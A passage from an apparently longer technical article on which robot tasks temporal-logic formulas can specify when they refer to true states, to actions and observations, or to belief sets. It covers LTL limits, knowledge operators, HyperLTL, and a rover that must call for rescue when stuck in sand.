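SafeManip's monitors read exact positions from a simulator. A robot in a real building has only its own actions and sensor readings, so it may be unable to determine whether "at the goal" is true. In *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) examine which tasks a formula can specify, depending on whether its atomic propositions refer to the robot's true states, to its actions and observations, or to the set of states it could be in.

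### Complete traces and reduced views

A complete trace lists the state x, the action u and the observation y at every step of a run:

x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, …

The robot is in x₁, takes action u₁, arrives in x₂ and gets the reading y₁. A task is a set of complete traces, the ones in which the robot does what the engineer wants. Formulas usually refer to only part of this information, and Sakçak and colleagues compare three reduced views:

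| View | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| States | x₁, x₂, x₃, … |
| Actions and observations | u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, … |
| Possible states | the set of states the robot could be in after each step |

A program can compute the third view from the second if it is given the states the robot might have started in. After each step, it collects every state that the action could lead to from the current set of possible states, then discards those in which the robot couldn't have got the sensor reading it did.

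A task T passes the test for a view c if no run in T looks the same in c as a run outside T. In symbols, c⁻¹(c(T)) = T, which means that the runs sharing a view with some run in T are exactly the runs in T.

If a task fails the test, no formula over that view can specify it. Two runs that look the same make the same propositions true at the same steps, so a formula must be true of both or false of both. This holds for LTL and for any other logic that evaluates formulas on one run at a time.

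### Lost in a partly lit building

In one of the paper's examples, a robot moves around a grid of lit and dark cells. It starts either in the bottom left facing east or in the top right facing west, and it doesn't know which. Its light sensor reports "light" or "unclear" in a lit cell, and "dark" or "unclear" in a dark one.

A smaller version with four cells in a row has the same difficulty:

| Cell | 1 | 2 (goal) | 3 | 4 |
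|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | lit | lit | dark | dark |

The robot starts in cell 1 facing right or in cell 4 facing left. Suppose it alternates forever between driving one cell forward and turning round. Here are three of its possible runs:

| Run | Cells | Readings | Keeps visiting the goal? | Resolves the ambiguity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, … | always unclear | Yes | No |
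| B | 4, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3, … | always unclear | No | No |
| C | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, … | light once, otherwise unclear | Yes | Yes |

The task "visit the goal again and again" is written GF goal, a formula over states. Runs A and B have the same actions and observations, but only A satisfies the task, so no formula over actions and observations can specify it. A formula over the set of states the robot could be in can't specify it either, because these sets are also the same in both runs. The robot could be in cell 1 or 4 at the start, then in cell 2 or 3, and so on.

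The task "resolve the ambiguity" can be written as a formula over observations, F(light ∨ dark), which requires the robot to eventually read either light or dark. One such reading is enough because the robot's moves are predictable, so it can keep track of its position afterwards. No formula over states can specify this task, because runs A and C pass through the same states but only C completes it. A formula over the set of states the robot could be in can specify it, by requiring that this set eventually contain only one state.

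The answers depend on the robot's sensors as well as on the task. If a goal detector replaces the light sensor, runs A and B no longer produce the same readings, because the detector responds only in A. All three views can then specify "visit the goal again and again".

The same formula can also mean different things in different views. Sakçak and colleagues give each state a proposition that, in the third view, is true whenever the robot could be in that state. In run B the robot never visits cell 2, so GF goal is false if *goal* refers to its true state. But cell 2 keeps being a possible state, so the formula is true if *goal* refers to possible states. Using possible states makes GF goal easier to satisfy but makes the prohibition G ¬epoxy stricter, since the robot must always be able to rule out being on the epoxy.

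An instruction such as "find out where you are" does not specify whether the robot may get lost again afterwards. The paper describes a robot that moves imprecisely and can recognise landmarks along the walls, so it may work out its position near a landmark and lose track of it later. If *localised* means that only one position is possible, FG localised requires the robot to know its position at all times from some point on, while GF localised allows it to get lost as long as it always recovers.

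### Which views can specify which tasks

The paper proves that any task that passes the test for possible states also passes the test for actions and observations. Two runs with the same actions and observations also have the same possible states, because the program computes those states from the actions, the observations, and the set of starting states, which is the same for both runs. A task that passes the test for possible states must therefore include both runs or neither.

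The converse is false, as one of the paper's examples shows. A robot starts in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor. Its sensor measures the distance to the left-hand wall but sometimes reports it with a minus sign, and the task is to get at least one negative reading. A formula over observations can specify this easily, but a formula over the robot's possible states cannot, because the robot infers that it is in cell 3 whether the reading is 3 or −3.

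If the robot in the corridor has no sensor, even the task "visit cell 1", written F cell1, can only be specified by a formula over states. A robot that starts in cell 1 and always drives right satisfies the task, but one that starts in cell 2 and always drives right does not. Both take the same actions, so a formula over actions can't distinguish them.

These examples give four combinations:

| Task | States | Actions and observations | Possible states |
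|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting the goal, with a goal detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resolve the ambiguity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Get a negative reading | No | Yes | No |
| Visit cell 1, with no sensor | Yes | No | No |

Three other combinations have at least one "Yes". Sakçak and colleagues conclude that no task has any of these combinations when the formulas are in LTL, but two steps in their argument fail.

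A task can pass the tests for states and actions but fail the test for possible states. Suppose a robot without sensors starts in one of two rooms, and on each move it can stay or swap rooms. The task is to stay on the first move. We can tell whether the robot stayed from its states alone or from its actions alone. But it could be in either room before and after every move, so the set of possible states never changes, and we can't tell from it whether the robot stayed.

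The other is the claim that an LTL formula over states has an equivalent over actions and observations whenever the task passes the test for that view. Suppose a robot starts in a room with the lamp off. It can press the switch or leave, and nothing changes after it leaves. "Leave with the lamp on" is a simple F formula over states. The same formula works for possible states, because the robot always knows its state. Over actions, the task is to press the switch an odd number of times before leaving. The actions determine whether the robot succeeds, so the task passes the test. But LTL can't express it, by the same theorem in Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983) that rules out "a marker at every second step".

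These examples show that two of the three combinations the paper excludes do occur. The paper uses the same faulty step to exclude the third, a task that only a formula over possible states can specify, so it doesn't show that this combination is impossible for LTL.

### Calling for rescue when stuck

The paper doesn't discuss rescue, but we can apply its test to the requirement that a robot call for help whenever it gets stuck:

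G(stuck → F call)

Suppose a rover's only sensor counts the turns of its wheels. On firm ground the rover moves, and in soft sand the wheels spin while it stays where it is, but the count is the same. There are four cases:

| | Rover moving | Rover stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Never calls | meets the requirement | violates it |
| Calls | meets the requirement | meets it |

The two runs in the first row have the same actions and readings, but only one meets the requirement. So no formula over actions and observations, or over possible states, can specify it. A formula over actual states alone may not be enough either. If a call doesn't change the state, the two runs with a stuck rover have the same states, but only one meets the requirement. The formula has to combine the state *stuck* with the action *call*. An engineer watching the rover from outside could evaluate this formula, but the rover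 could not.

A rover can still meet a requirement that it can't evaluate. This rover could do so by calling for help all the time. The engineer might prevent that by adding G(call → stuck), which forbids false alarms. No controller can then guarantee both requirements, because it has to choose the same actions in both runs. If it calls, it raises a false alarm on firm ground, and if it doesn't, it fails to report being stuck in the sand.

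Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, proved a general version of this for the alarm systems of satellites and space rovers. If a faulty run and a healthy one look the same for as long as the alarm is allowed to wait, the alarm can't be both complete (it reports every fault) and correct (it never reports a fault that hasn't happened). Sometimes the two runs look different only after the system acts. In their example, nobody can detect a burnt-out light bulb until someone tries to switch it on.

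The rescue formulas in the earlier GR(1) examples avoided this problem by assuming that the controller can detect when the robot is stuck. A real robot may need another sensor to do this. In April 2005, NASA's Mars rover Opportunity had driven nearly 40 metres of a planned 90-metre drive when its wheels began to slip, according to *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005). The wheels dug more than 10 centimetres into a ripple of sand, and JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) reports that it took more than five weeks to get the rover out. By October, the rover was using camera images to measure how far it had moved and comparing that distance with the turns of its wheels. On one drive, this check measured 44.5% slip, above the 40% limit, and stopped the rover after about five metres.

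With such a check, the engineer can write G(highSlip → F call), a formula over actions and observations. It is equivalent to the original requirement only if slip readings are high exactly when the robot is stuck.

### Knowledge and comparisons between runs

Logics of knowledge add an operator K to temporal logic. K φ is true at some point in a run if φ is true in every run that has looked the same to the robot so far. The engineer can then ask the rover to call for help when it is in a position to know that it is stuck, and only then:

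G(K stuck → F call) ∧ G(call → K stuck)

The rover that only counts wheel turns can meet this requirement by never calling, since it never knows that it is stuck. The engineer therefore also has to check G(stuck → F K stuck), which means that whenever the rover is stuck, it eventually knows that it is. The result of this check depends on an accurate model of the sensors. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025) points out that a robot's knowledge in this sense is reliable relative to its observations, but not necessarily about the real world.

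HyperLTL compares runs directly by giving them names. In this formula, *same* means that runs r and s have the same action and reading at the current step:

∀r ∀s (G same → (F stuckᵣ → F stuckₛ))

One requirement is that if two runs always look the same to the rover, then either both get stuck or neither does. No LTL formula expresses this, for the same reason that none expresses the requirement of a warning before a possible crash. Suppose a run on firm ground and a run that gets stuck have the same actions and readings. A system with only one of these runs satisfies the requirement, but a system with both violates it.

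*A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) gives HyperLTL formulas for several questions of this kind, including whether an observer can detect a fault, predict one or work out the system's state. Engineers can use the same model checker for all of them. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to systems that involve chance.

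Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) proved in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* that CTL* extended with knowledge operators and HyperCTL*, which contains HyperLTL, can each express requirements that the other can't. Of the two, only HyperCTL* can impose a single temporal requirement on several runs at once, but it can't relate an unlimited number of runs at some later moment, as the knowledge operator K does.

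Comparing runs is also useful when the robot can see everything. Wang, Nalluri and Pajic (2019), in *Hyperproperties for Robotics*, use HyperLTL to plan routes that are as short as possible, that still work after a disturbance, or that hide the robot's location from an observer. For runs that begin in the same place, the requirement that r be a shortest route to the goal is:

∃r ∀s (¬goalₛ U goalᵣ)

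Wang and colleagues' formula for requiring that no other run s reaches the goal before run r is too weak, because the part meant to compare arrival times, F(goalᵣ → F goalₛ), is true whenever r is away from the goal for even one step. Using automata to check that some run is at least as good as all others quickly becomes impractical, so they limit the length of the plan and use a solver for logical constraints.
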